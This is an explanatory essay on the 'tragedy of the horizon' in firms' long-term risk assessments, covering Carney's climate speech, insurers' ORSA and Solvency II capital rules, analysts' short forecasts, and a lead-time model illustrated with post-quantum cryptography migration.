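# The tragedy of the horizon in firms' assessments of their own long-term risks

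## What is the tragedy of the horizon, and what is a risk self-assessment?

The tragedy of the horizon is harm that falls beyond the period decision-makers consider, so they have little incentive to prevent it. Mark Carney introduced the phrase in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (2015), a speech about climate change. He gave it as Governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The problem extends beyond climate, because firms commonly plan three to five years ahead and some threats that could ruin them take decades to arrive.

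Insurers are useful for studying the problem because the law requires them to write down their risks. In the European Union and many other jurisdictions, an insurer must regularly carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), in which it examines its own risks and the capital it needs to withstand them. The insurer can identify only the threats that fall within the period the assessment covers.

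### Carney's argument

Carney spoke to insurers at Lloyd's of London on 29 September 2015, ten weeks before the Paris climate negotiations. He told them that the number of registered weather-related loss events had tripled since the 1980s, and that inflation-adjusted insurance losses from those events had risen from around $10 billion a year in the 1980s to around $50 billion a year over the previous decade. He warned that far worse might follow and asked why so little was being done about climate change.

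Carney argued that the catastrophic effects of climate change will arrive after the current business cycle has ended and today's politicians have left office. They also lie beyond the period that central banks and similar authorities have a mandate to consider. The horizon for monetary policy is two to three years. For financial stability it is somewhat longer, typically extending to the end of the credit cycle (the swing of lending from boom to bust and back), which Carney put at about a decade. He added in a footnote that credit ratings typically cover only the next three to five years.

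This can happen without anyone being foolish. A central banker who keeps inflation on target for three years has done the job that parliament set. The people who would have to pay for prevention are not the people who would suffer without it, and Carney described the result as a cost to future generations that the present one "has no direct incentive to fix". In 2015 he attributed short horizons to "most actors", while *A New Horizon* (Carney, 2019) attributes them more narrowly to banks, investors and financial policymakers.

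Short horizons lead to tragedy because delay makes climate change harder to deal with. Otherwise, a central bank with a ten-year view could ignore the danger until it was ten years away and deal with it then. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, the total that people have emitted so far, and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a century. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, a fixed total that the world can still emit. Each year of delay uses up part of the budget and leaves less room for a gradual adjustment.

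The longer the world waits to cut emissions, the faster it must cut them to stay within a fixed budget. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that the budget is *B* = 30 years of emissions at today's rate, and that emissions stay level for *t* years and then fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years. The decline uses up *T*/2 years' worth of emissions, so *T* = 2(*B* − *t*). If cuts start immediately, the world has 60 years to reach zero and must cut about 1.7% of today's emissions each year. After a 10-year delay, it has 40 years and the yearly cut rises to 2.5%. After a 20-year delay, it has 20 years and the yearly cut is 5%, three times the cut needed with an immediate start.

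Carney concluded that by the time climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, "it may already be too late". Decision-makers notice the threat at roughly the time the inexpensive responses stop being available.

Carney contrasted this with an older idea, the tragedy of the commons, in which many people share a resource such as a fishery, each gains by taking more, and together they ruin it. He said the solution to that problem lies in property rights and supply management, so that somebody owns the fish or limits the catch. Those remedies work between people who are alive at the same time and can bargain or sue, which people not yet born cannot do. The two problems overlap more than Carney suggested, since emitters also share one atmosphere, and a firm with a hundred-year horizon might still leave the damage to others.

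### How the damage reaches a balance sheet

Carney named three channels through which climate change could hurt insurers and the wider financial system.

Physical risk is loss from the effects of a changing climate, such as floods, storms and heat. His example was Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. Lloyd's estimated that, all else being equal, the 20-centimetre rise in sea level at the tip of Manhattan since the 1950s increased insured losses from the storm by 30% in New York alone.

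Liability risk is the chance that people who have suffered climate damage will seek compensation from the companies they hold responsible, and so from those companies' insurers. Such claims could come decades after the emissions. Asbestos claims are a precedent. In the United States alone, they were expected to cost insurers $85 billion, almost three times as much as Hurricane Sandy. Carney thought it was too early to push the comparison far, and noted that climate cases had so far mostly failed in court.

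Transition risk is loss from the move to a low-carbon economy, such as a fall in the value of fossil-fuel assets. Carney used an estimate that the carbon budget for two degrees of warming was between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. If that was even roughly right, companies could never burn most of their reserves without expensive carbon-capture technology. British insurers managed almost £2 trillion of assets, and 19% of the companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, were in natural resources and extraction.

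Serious physical damage may be decades away, but a transition loss can occur as soon as investors or governments change their expectations about the future. That loss can fall within the period covered by an ordinary business plan, even though the warming that prompted it lies far beyond that period.

General insurers, which cover property and accidents, also have an option that most firms lack. They mostly sell short policies, so they can raise the price or withdraw when the risk grows. For that reason, Carney thought them well placed to manage physical risk in the near term. The loss then falls on others. In extreme cases in the Caribbean, householders could no longer buy private cover, mortgage lending dried up, property values collapsed and people abandoned whole neighbourhoods. Britain had set up a publicly backed scheme, Flood Re, to keep flood insurance affordable for half a million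 homes at the highest risk. Some of the loss may also return to the insurer, because when its underwriters prudently stop covering a stretch of coast, the buildings its own asset managers hold there lose value.

### An abrupt correction, and Carney's remedies

Carney warned that an abrupt end to the tragedy of the horizon would be "in itself a financial stability risk". If investors revised their view of a large class of assets all at once, they could destabilise markets, turn paper losses into real ones and leave credit tight for a long time. He wanted a transition that began early and followed a predictable path, so that prices could adjust gradually.

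This explains why his remedies were so mild. He left climate policy to elected governments, and he rejected a proposal to speed up green investment by adjusting the capital rules for banks and insurers. He argued that using financial stability rules for other purposes had proved dangerous in the past.

Carney's first proposal was disclosure. Nearly 400 schemes for reporting climate information already existed, with different scopes and standards, so he suggested that an industry-led task force design a single voluntary standard for companies that produce or emit carbon. These companies would publish their current emissions and their plans for a world with net-zero emissions. Carney did not expect investors to agree about what the figures meant. Sceptics and believers could each invest according to their views, and prices would adjust as opinion shifted.

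He also proposed a carbon price corridor, in which governments would publish an indicative minimum and maximum price for carbon that rose over time until it matched the full cost of the damage. Even if the price started far too low, firms would have a number to put into their models. The last remedy was stress testing, in which a firm works out what a severe but plausible event would do to its finances. Insurers already did this for storms, and Carney thought it could act as a "time machine" for risks that grow over the years.

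Carney's diagnosis was about incentives, but all three remedies supply information. They don't lengthen a central bank's mandate or change what a manager gains by looking ahead. Carney also said that better information would bring the adjustment forward only if government policy was credible.

### The one-year capital requirement

Solvency II is the European Union's set of rules on insurers' capital, governance and reporting. Carney cited it in the speech as a good example of internationally consistent standards. Two parts of it are relevant here, and they cover different time horizons.

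The shorter-sighted part is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), the capital an insurer must hold to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, measured over one year. The legal definition appears in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page in the online rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU's insurance authority. Let *L* be the amount by which the insurer's basic own funds, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, fall over the next twelve months. The SCR is the amount that *L* has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding:

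P(*L* > SCR) = 0.5%

The calculation covers the insurer's existing business and the new business it expects to write in the next twelve months. It includes underwriting, market, credit and operational risk, but only to the extent that the insurer can quantify them. Operational risk here excludes the risks of strategic decisions and of damage to reputation.

British insurers were already holding capital to a one-in-200 standard before Solvency II applied, and Carney credited that capital with carrying them through 2011, one of the worst years for insured losses on record. But the standard covers only one year at a time. An insurer with an independent 0.5% chance of a one-in-200 loss each year would have about a 14% chance of at least one in thirty years (1 − 0.995³⁰). The annual chance can also change. If a warmer climate doubles the flood risk on some coast in 2050, an insurer that sells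 one-year policies there will see the change in its SCR in about 2049, unless markets reprice its assets sooner.

### The insurer's own assessment

The ORSA exists partly to cover what the SCR leaves out. IAIS's *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026), from the international association of insurance supervisors, describes it as the process by which an insurer analyses its long-term viability, "extending beyond the timeframe used to determine regulatory capital requirements". In the EU, every insurer and reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) must carry one out. American regulators introduced their version in 2011, and the model law behind it, which took effect in 2015, covers large and medium-sized insurers, according to NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, a page by the association of US state insurance commissioners.

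The assessment is the firm's "own" in that the firm chooses its methods instead of applying a formula set by supervisors. Under EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), which contains the guidelines in use since 2016, these methods can range from simple stress tests to elaborate models of the firm's capital, but filling in templates or merely producing a report does not count as compliance.

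European law does specify the questions an insurer must answer. The insurer must work out its overall solvency needs, meaning the capital and other resources it needs given its particular risks, the amount of risk it has decided to tolerate, and its strategy. It must check that it will continuously meet the regulatory capital requirements and hold enough money for future claims. It must also assess how far its own risks depart from the assumptions behind the SCR, so that it does not accept the official number unchecked.

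An imaginary company insures houses along one coast. Staff from across the firm list the material risks, including those nobody can quantify, such as a collapse in its reputation after a dispute over claims. For each risk, the firm decides whether to hold capital against it, reduce it (for example by buying reinsurance), or do both. It then tests the results against bad scenarios, such as two severe storms in one season followed by a jump in the price of reinsurance. It may also run a reverse stress test, which starts from the firm's failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. If the firm plans to raise new capital in a crisis, EIOPA expects it to consider that other insurers may be trying to do the same at the same time.

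Under the guidelines, the board should steer how staff perform the assessment, challenge the assumptions, including those behind the SCR, and use what it learns when it approves the firm's capital plans. EIOPA lists four documents that the firm must have: a policy that says how and how often it conducts the ORSA, a record of each assessment, an internal report, and a report for the supervisor. The record should be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work. It gives the solvency needs over one year and over a longer period, and describes how the board challenged the results.

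EIOPA's *Deadlines* requires firms to submit the supervisor's copy within two weeks of the end of the assessment. EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report* requires this copy to contain the results and the firm's conclusions, the methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the capital the firm thinks it needs with the capital the rules require and the capital it has. The firm must also describe the quantifiable risks that the SCR does not reflect, and quantify them where the gap is significant, a requirement that matters for long-term threats.

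The directive states that the ORSA does not serve to calculate a capital requirement. A supervisor who wants an insurer to hold more capital must use a separate power, which has its own conditions. An insurer that finds a ruinous flood in its scenario for 2060 therefore does not automatically have to hold more capital against it. This rule gives firms less reason to hide bad news, but also less reason to act on it.

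### The link to the business plan

A firm's planning horizon is the period its business plan covers, commonly three to five years. Its assessment horizon is the period its ORSA covers, which may be longer.

The rules tie the ORSA closely to the firm's business plan. The results must feed into business planning, capital management and product design, and EIOPA expects a firm to use the ORSA to assess any major strategic decision before taking it, at least by working out how the last assessment would change. A new plan also creates new risks for the ORSA to cover. This link is sensible, because a firm could easily ignore an assessment unconnected to its actual plans.

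But the link to the business plan also gives the assessment a natural end point. EIOPA says an insurer must project its capital needs at least over its business planning period and take a medium- or long-term view "as appropriate". The firm has to judge how far beyond the plan it is appropriate to look. Some of the national definitions that IAIS collected tie the assessment more closely to the plan. The American one concerns the risks associated with an insurer's "current business plan", and Singapore's calls for a time horizon consistent with the one the insurer uses in its business planning. But Peru's expressly includes the long term.

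So an ORSA can extend beyond the timeframe of regulatory capital and still end decades before the damage that worried Carney. Where that timeframe is one year, for example, a three-year projection is enough to extend beyond it.

European legislators have since written the annual assessment into Solvency II itself through Directive (EU) 2025/2. The law had previously required an assessment only "regularly". Small and non-complex insurers may do it every two years, as may some captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks. The directive also adds to the ORSA an analysis of economic and financial developments, which must cover climate change and pandemics, among other things. An insurer must still reassess without delay if its risks change significantly between scheduled assessments.

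Meanwhile, EIOPA (2026) consulted until July 2026 on shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including the ORSA set, to reduce administrative burdens. The proposal would delete about 83 of 294 guidelines, some because the revised law makes them redundant and others because firms already do what they prescribe. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, summarised European actuaries' objection to the second reason, which is that firms may behave consistently because a guideline exists and stop once it is deleted. The shortened set is due to apply from 30 January 2027, together with the wider revision of Solvency II.

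### Why compare insurers with AI developers?

Developers of the most capable AI systems also assess their own severe risks. They publish rules for assessing and limiting these risks, known as safety frameworks, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how recent models crossed capability thresholds that triggered stronger protections under these frameworks. In both industries, the firm that profits from the business also judges its dangers, and outsiders depend on how far ahead it looks. Insurers have long records of storms and claims, but *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) found that AI developers often have to rely on forecasts because they lack historical data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers frontier AI too fast-moving and too general-purpose for conventional actuarial methods.

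## Why do firms' assessments stop after three to five years?

Most assessments end when the business plan ends, because the plan supplies the figures they need. Other factors also discourage firms from looking further ahead. Capital rules use a one-year horizon, property insurers can change their prices every year, long-range forecasts are poor, and managers and their investors gain little from a longer view. Most of these reasons are sensible individually, which helps explain why firms keep taking the short view.

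### The plan supplies the numbers

To project its finances, an insurer needs to know how many policies it will sell each year, what it will charge, what it will spend and how it will invest the premiums. Staff have worked out these figures, and the board has approved them, only for the years in the business plan. The imaginary insurer of coastal houses may plan to cover 20,000 homes in three years' time. To estimate the cost of a flood in 2050, it has to guess whether it will still insure 20,000 homes on that coast, or 5,000, or none. If staff made that guess, they would in effect be writing the company's strategy for 2050, which is the board's job. They can avoid this by ending the assessment where the plan ends.

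In 2018 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms that made up 90% of the UK banking sector and held more than £11 trillion in assets. Their planning horizons averaged four years, according to the Bank of England's *Transition in thinking* (2018). The PRA expected the full financial effects of climate change, and the strictest policies against it, to come later than that. A bank that issues a 25-year mortgage on a house near the sea can therefore be exposed to that house for about 20 years beyond its planning horizon.

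A short planning horizon doesn't prevent a bank from assessing climate risk further ahead, but few banks had done so. The PRA judged that 10% took a long-term view and involved their boards. Another 60% treated climate risk as a financial risk but from a fairly narrow, short-term perspective, and the remaining 30% saw it mainly as a matter of reputation and social responsibility.

The PRA's average describes banks' plans, and an insurer's ORSA may extend further. But Merz, Widman and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Scenario Considerations for U.S. Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a guide from the American Academy of Actuaries, call the horizons of American ORSAs "generally quite short term" for climate change. This is a professional judgement, which they don't support with a survey. They count one to five years as short term and 15 to 50 years as long term. They give the threshold at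 which a risk becomes material for the American ORSA as 5% of pre-tax income or 0.5% of total assets. An insurer that applies this threshold only to this year's accounts will miss a much larger loss due in 2050.

### Capital and contracts that last one year

Insurers build models, collect data and hire staff to calculate the SCR, which covers a one-year horizon, and they have the same resources available for the ORSA. The capital requirement also gives them more reason to take short-term precautions than long-term ones. Buying reinsurance for the coming storm season may let an insurer hold less capital this year, but spending the same money on reducing flood damage in 2050 does not change its capital requirement.

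In *Are financial markets ‘short-termist’?*, Philip Booth, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argued that regulation had shortened the horizons of institutions that ought to have the longest ones. He said it had led institutional investors to hold fewer shares for the long term. He added that accounting rules let companies recognise profits sooner but don't necessarily reflect the value that very long-term investments create. He was writing before Solvency II applied, so he was criticising earlier rules.

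The short policies that Carney described give property insurers a further reason not to look far ahead. Suppose, with invented figures, that storm damage costs an insurer an average of £400 a year for each house and that the cost rises by 3% a year. If the insurer sets each year's premium to match the previous year's cost, it loses no more than about £20 per house in any of the next 20 years. If it instead fixed the premium at £400 for all 20 years, it would lose a total of about £2,750 per house. With yearly contracts, the insurer has little need to predict how large the risk will be in 20 years.

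This approach has worked fairly well so far. Hurricane Andrew caused serious difficulties for insurers in the early 1990s, but they have since improved their models, paid closer attention to how much they insure in any one place, and adjusted their cover and prices. The Bank of England judged that the industry had generally withstood more recent severe weather.

However, repricing protects an insurer only if the insurer notices that the risk has risen. Merz and colleagues distinguish the risk of events such as floods, which insurers estimate from historical records, from the risk that such events will become more frequent or intense. The worst events are rare, so recent changes may not yet appear in the records, and an insurer can underprice even next year's policy. An insurer may also have to leave a high-risk area, which avoids the claims but loses the customers, and a one-year calculation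 doesn't show that loss in advance.

A life insurer can't rely on yearly repricing to the same extent. It may sell a pension to a 65-year-old on fixed terms and still be paying it 30 years later, and it buys long-lasting investments to fund those payments. Merz and colleagues advise life insurers to consider where these investments are, how much carbon they involve, and how gradual warming could affect illness and death. Their advice to property insurers focuses more on storms, reinsurance prices and whether to leave certain areas.

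The one-year capital rule captures part of a life insurer's long-term risk, because the liabilities in the SCR calculation include payments due decades from now. If the insurer learns this year that its customers will live two years longer than it had assumed, the cost of all the extra payments counts as a loss this year. But the rule captures only what changes the valuation within twelve months. The insurer's projections of its own sales, costs and investment decisions still come from a plan that covers a few years, so it can have detailed projections of its customers' deaths in 2055 without any figures for its own business in 2032.

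### Forecasts get worse with distance

Insurers also depend on other people's forecasts when they assess the shares and bonds they own. In *All Swans Are Black in the Dark*, Naqvi, Burke and colleagues (2017) studied how far ahead those forecasts extend. They worked for the 2° Investing Initiative, a think tank that aims to align finance with climate goals. They examined valuation models, published research and credit-rating methods, and discussed their findings with analysts in New York, London and Paris.

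An analyst who values a company usually forecasts its cash flows in detail for three to five years, then assumes that the last forecast cash flow will grow forever at a rate based on the growth of the whole economy. In a Bloomberg database of analysts' forecasts, 74% concerned the next three years and 94% the next five, while fewer than 1% were for ten years ahead or more. If a new technology will ruin the company in year eight, the valuation won't reflect this unless the damage has begun by year five or the analyst adjusts the later figures by hand. Some analysts do make adjustments, and one told Naqvi and colleagues that analysts allow for long-term risks by changing the long-term growth rate by one or two per cent.

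Credit ratings work in a similar way. In 2015 the rating agency Moody's classified industries by their exposure to environmental risk. Coal miners were already suffering the effects, or would within three years, and this counted against their ratings. Carmakers and oil refiners were clearly exposed, but Moody's did not expect material effects for at least three years. For the large integrated oil companies, it expected none for at least five. It left the ratings of these last two groups unchanged, but thought it might change them later.

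Analysts have good reason to distrust longer forecasts. Naqvi and colleagues cite research on about 170,000 share-price targets that analysts issued between 1999 and 2012. In five of those 14 years, the average target was more than 20% off the actual price just twelve months later. Companies also have trouble predicting the results of their own plans. New Equipment Digest's *Maybe Companies Aren't So Focused Short Term* describes mergers that managers justified with long-run savings that never arrived. At one of the think tank's workshops, a former head of equity research at a large bank asked for more than a list of long-term risks: "Tell me what the risk is and when it will happen."

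An analyst who extrapolates is making a long-range forecast that nothing important will change. This may be less accurate than a rough estimate of a change already under way. Naqvi and colleagues illustrate this with Peabody Energy, the world's largest private coal producer in 2011. That year, 92% of the new power-generating capacity proposed in the United States used fuels other than coal, and 77% of the capacity due to close was coal-fired. Yet until October 2015, more analysts recommended buying Peabody's shares than selling them. The company's market value fell from $18 billion in 2011 to $38 million in 2016, when it filed for bankruptcy.

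Peabody's collapse is weaker evidence for the importance of long horizons than it first appears. It took five years, a period that a careful analyst would have forecast in detail. Moody's and S&P, whose ratings cover about the next three to five years, rated Peabody's debt below investment grade from 2011 through 2014. The analysts who recommended the shares expected exports and Australian mines to make up for falling American demand. Their forecasts extended far enough to cover the decline, but they misjudged it.

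### How much value lies beyond year five

Short forecasts matter because much of an investment's value comes from cash flows beyond the next few years. Using valuation models from the research firm Morningstar for 107 large American companies, Naqvi and colleagues estimated that over 82% of the value of shares came from cash flows more than five years away. For utilities, over 65% came from cash flows more than 20 years away. Their separate estimate of the later share of value for a typical institutional portfolio of 40% shares and 60% bonds was two thirds.

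They also state in their summary that about 80% of the value of a long-term investor's portfolio comes after year five, but they don't specify the portfolio. That figure fits shares alone better than a mix of shares and bonds. If shares have 82% of their value beyond year five and the whole portfolio, which is 60% bonds, has two thirds, the bonds must have about 56%. For the whole portfolio to reach 80%, the bonds would need about 79%, which would make them nearly as dependent on the distant future as shares. Two thirds is therefore the better figure for an investor who holds both, and an insurer with more than 60% in bonds may have a lower one.

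These percentages come from the models that Naqvi and colleagues criticise, in which profits grow forever. They measure how much today's prices depend on assumptions about the distant future, not how much money investors will receive then or how much of it is at risk.

In 2017, Naqvi and colleagues named artificial intelligence among the long-term risks that investors were likely to misprice. They had in mind commercial losses, such as those from automation in services and transport and from the failure of businesses that rely on human labour. They cited a prediction that the market for AI would mature by 2024 and argued that analysts without a ten-year horizon might not price its effects. A five-year forecast made in 2017 would have ended in 2022, only two years before that date.

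### Careers, bonuses and clients

A chief executive who spends £10 million this year on protection against a flood in 2050 reports a lower profit now and will probably have left long before the protection is useful. A successor can also report a higher profit by skipping the spending, so the company can remain unprotected even if neither executive is careless.

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) studied how managers respond to a much nearer deadline. They surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed others. They asked what each company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said it would delay a new project, even at a small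 sacrifice in value. On a separate question, 78% were willing to give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

Fear for their careers seemed to matter more to these executives than bonuses did. More than three quarters agreed that managers want to hit targets partly because they are concerned about their outside reputation, while the executives were evenly divided about the role of bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." If that is right, paying bonuses over a longer period would remove only part of the pressure.

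Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached took part in the survey, and what they said they would do may differ from what they do. The sacrifices they admitted to were small or moderate. Many believed they were choosing the lesser evil, since investors severely punish even a narrowly missed earnings target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, concluded that companies destroyed more value by striving for earnings targets than investors had lost in the high-profile frauds of the period. Both papers concern quarterly and annual results. They show that managers will sacrifice long-term value for short-term results, but not how the same managers would treat a threat 20 years away.

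Analysts' clients also focus on the near term. Analysts at banks and brokerage firms earn revenue when their clients trade, so hedge funds, which trade often, bring in much of this revenue. A study by the 2° Investing Initiative and the consultancy Mercer found that even managers of long-only share funds, which do not bet on prices falling, kept their shares for an average of only 21 months. An analyst who expects a share to collapse in six years can sensibly advise such a client to buy it. Pension funds and insurers have obligations that last for decades, but they often invest through managers who trade this quickly and whose performance targets and bonuses rarely extend beyond five years.

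Most of the analysts Naqvi and colleagues interviewed thought that the lack of demand was enough to explain the lack of long-term research, but some managing directors at rating agencies and research firms said their job was to be accurate whatever their clients wanted. Causation could also run the other way, since investors who receive only short-term research may trade more often as a result. The think tank's survey of analysts was tiny, with ten or fewer answers to some questions, so the trading records are better evidence than the analysts' opinions.

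### Are companies and markets too short-sighted?

People have argued for decades about whether these pressures make companies and markets too short-sighted overall. Surveys in the 1960s found that firms expected an investment to pay for itself within three to five years, although machines in Britain lasted more than 15 years on average. In *The Short Long*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Davies (2011) reviewed that research and then looked for short-sightedness in share prices.

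Haldane and Davies used data on 624 companies listed in the United States and Britain between 1980 and 2009 to estimate how accurately investors value future payments. A share's price should reflect the dividends and future share price that investors can reasonably expect, after allowing for interest rates and the company's risk. Their estimate, *x*, measures how much of its proper value a payment keeps for each year that investors must wait for it. Investors value the future correctly if *x* is 1, while an *x* of 0.95 means they undervalue a payment by 5% for each year of delay.

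For 1985 to 1994, they estimated *x* at 1.001, which shows no sign of short-sightedness. For 1995 to 2004, the estimate was 0.938, and it was significantly below 1 in all seven industries they examined. At that rate, investors would value a payment due in ten years at only about 53% of its proper value. They summarised the result as excess discounting of 5% to 10% a year and concluded that short-sightedness was rising.

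That conclusion rests on comparing one decade with another. The average of the 20 yearly estimates was 0.9935, which is close to no effect. David Miles, the economist whose method Haldane and Davies adapted, had earlier found short-sightedness in British share prices between 1980 and 1988, which partly overlaps the decade in which they found none.

Booth also objected to the interpretation. In a passage reproduced in Anti-Dismal's *Are financial markets ‘short-termist’?* (2011), he pointed out that savers may have many reasons to demand a higher return for waiting longer. A market that reflects their wishes is working properly. This is a serious problem for the test, because a value of *x* below 1 could come from a mistake, from savers' preferences or from a long-term risk that the model leaves out.

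If stock markets force companies to neglect the future, investment and research should suffer across the economy. Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, looked for this damage in economy-wide data. Columbia University's *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* lists four supposed symptoms he examined: cuts in capital spending, share buybacks that starve companies of cash, falling research budgets and a stock market that fails to support long-term innovation. He found no clear support for them. His book argues that critics blame the stock market for problems that have other causes, according to the Oxford Business Law Blog's *Why Stock Market Short-Termism Is Not the Problem in the US* (2022). Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued similarly in 2017 that critics had been warning about short-termism for decades, and that corporate profits should have suffered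 by then if they were right.

Roe's evidence and the executives' admissions can both be correct, because one company may cut its research to meet a target while another expands its own, leaving the national total unchanged. Roe also complains, in Harvard Law School's *Misunderstanding how the world works*, that people define short-termism too broadly by including important social problems in it. A company that pollutes because the harm falls on others may still foresee the future very well.

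A short plan may also suit a company whose assets are short-lived. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is corporate thinking too short-term?* (2016), the average corporate asset lasts about six years in information technology, 11 in health care and 12 to 15 in consumer products. A five-year plan covers most of the life of a server, but only about a sixth of the life of a power station built to run for 30 years or of a pension that a life insurer may pay for as long. An average for the whole market can't show which firms' plans are too short for their business. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* therefore adapts the share-price method to individual American companies, using data from 1980 to 2013.

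More recent work suggests that investors care about the distant future but misjudge it. Kaminska (2024), an economist commenting on a new paper about share prices, describes the paper's simple valuation model, which combines investors' forecasts of company earnings with a constant discount rate. The model closely reproduced the movements of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and errors in forecasting long-term earnings growth drove much of the movement. If that explanation is right, asking analysts to look 20 years ahead will improve prices only when their forecasts are better than the extrapolations they replace.

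## When does a threat beyond the plan matter to a decision taken now?

A threat beyond the business plan matters now if protecting against it takes so long that the firm must start within the plan. A flood 25 years away can require a decision this year if the defences take long enough to build, while one six years away can safely wait if they can be built quickly.

### Lead time and the latest start date

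A firm can work out when it must act from four quantities, all measured in years. *H* is the planning horizon, and *R* is the review interval, the time between scheduled assessments. *T* is the time until the harm arrives, and *L* is the lead time needed to put a protective measure in place. The latest start date is *T* − *L* years from now. A firm that starts later will still be unprotected when the harm arrives.

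Suppose the imaginary insurer of coastal houses has a four-year plan and reviews its risks every year, so *H* = 4 and *R* = 1. It expects a ruinous flood in 25 years. If the only effective protection is a tidal barrier that takes 22 years to plan, finance and build, *L* = 22 and work must start by year 3. If the insurer can instead protect itself by not renewing its one-year policies, *L* = 1 and it can wait until year 24.

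| Case | Condition | Invented example (*H* = 4, *R* = 1) | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to wait | *T* and *T* − *L* both beyond *H* | *T* = 25, *L* = 1 | Year 24 |
| Tragedy of the horizon | *T* beyond *H*, *T* − *L* within it | *T* = 25, *L* = 22 | Year 3 |
| Ordinary planning | *T* and *T* − *L* both within *H* | *T* = 3, *L* = 1 | Year 2 |
| Reverse mismatch | *T* shorter than *R* or *L* | *T* = 2, *L* = 3 | A year ago |

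Waiting has advantages when it is safe. The insurer may learn that the flood is less likely than it thought, and it can use its money for other things in the meantime. If protection costs £10 million in year 24 and investments earn 5% a year, the insurer needs to set aside only about £3.1 million today.

In the tragedy of the horizon, nothing goes wrong during the four-year plan, but the barrier has to be started within that plan to be ready before the flood. If the insurer looks only as far ahead as each new plan, it will first see the flood in year 21. A barrier started then would be ready in year 43, 18 years after the flood.

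A reverse mismatch can arise in two ways, which need different remedies. If a threat is six months away and the next assessment is a year away, the firm may miss it even though preparing would take only a month. More frequent reviews would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help a firm that needs three years to prepare for a threat two years away. That firm has to prepare faster, limit the damage or postpone the threat. The last option is open to an AI developer, which can delay the release of its own model, but not to an insurer facing a storm.

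The tragedy of the horizon turns into a reverse mismatch if the firm does nothing. The flood gets a year closer every year, but the barrier still takes 22 years to build. Once year 3 has passed, the insurer has too little time left to build it, even though the flood is still more than two decades away. Carney warned of this situation when he suggested that action on climate change might come too late.

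### How far ahead must an assessment look?

Waiting is safe only if the firm will notice the threat in time, and this sets a minimum for the assessment horizon. Call that horizon *A*. In the worst case, the threat is just over *A* years away at one review, so the firm misses it. By the next review, it is just over *A* − *R* years away. The firm still needs *L* years to prepare, so *A* − *R* must be at least *L*:

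*A* ≥ *L* + *R*

An insurer that needs 22 years to prepare and reviews its risks every year must therefore look 23 years ahead. If it needs only one year to prepare, it must look only two years ahead, which its four-year plan already covers. A firm has to look far ahead when its protective measures are slow, however near or far the danger is, because the formula does not include the distance of the threat.

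The formula partly justifies property insurers' short horizons, but only if repricing or withdrawal protects the firm. An insurer whose whole business is on one coast could need much longer than a year to build a business elsewhere.

The firm must also estimate *L* honestly. The 22 years for the barrier include the time spent arguing about who should pay for it. If the insurer counts only the ten years of construction, it will conclude that it can wait until year 15, when it will be 12 years late.

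### A real lead time of ten to twenty years

Encryption is a real example. Much of the world's data depends on public-key cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Nobody had built such a machine as of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). But replacing the vulnerable methods is slow, because companies have to build new ones into products, customers have to buy those products, and technicians have to fit them into existing systems. Fully integrating a new standard into information systems usually takes 10 to 20 years, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report from the US standards agency NIST.

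NIST released its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024. At the historical pace, organisations would take 10 to 20 years to adopt them, finishing between 2034 and 2044. NIST plans to disallow the vulnerable methods under its standards after 2035, so only the fastest organisations would finish in time. A firm with a four-year planning horizon that waited until a code-breaking quantum computer was four years away would finish 6 to 16 years after the machine arrived.

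Encryption must be replaced earlier when the data it protects has to stay secret for years, because an attacker can copy the data today, store it, and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave cryptographers a simple test. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years the replacement will take exceed the years until such a machine arrives, some secrets will leak. For example, if the machine is 15 years away, medical records must stay private for five years and the replacement takes eight, a hospital must finish by year 10 and therefore start by year 2.

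The time available can also shrink suddenly. Google set itself a 2029 deadline for the switch in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, citing progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources an attack would need. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had been drafting an article that advised colleagues to take their time adapting internet protocols to the new digital signatures, which are much larger than the old ones. He dropped that advice once the deadline moved from 2035 to 2029. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), he argued that engineers now had to force the large signatures into formats designed for small ones, and warned that some security features built into computer chips might not be ready in time because hardware takes so long to change. For those chips, the threat has moved from the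 tragedy of the horizon towards a reverse mismatch.

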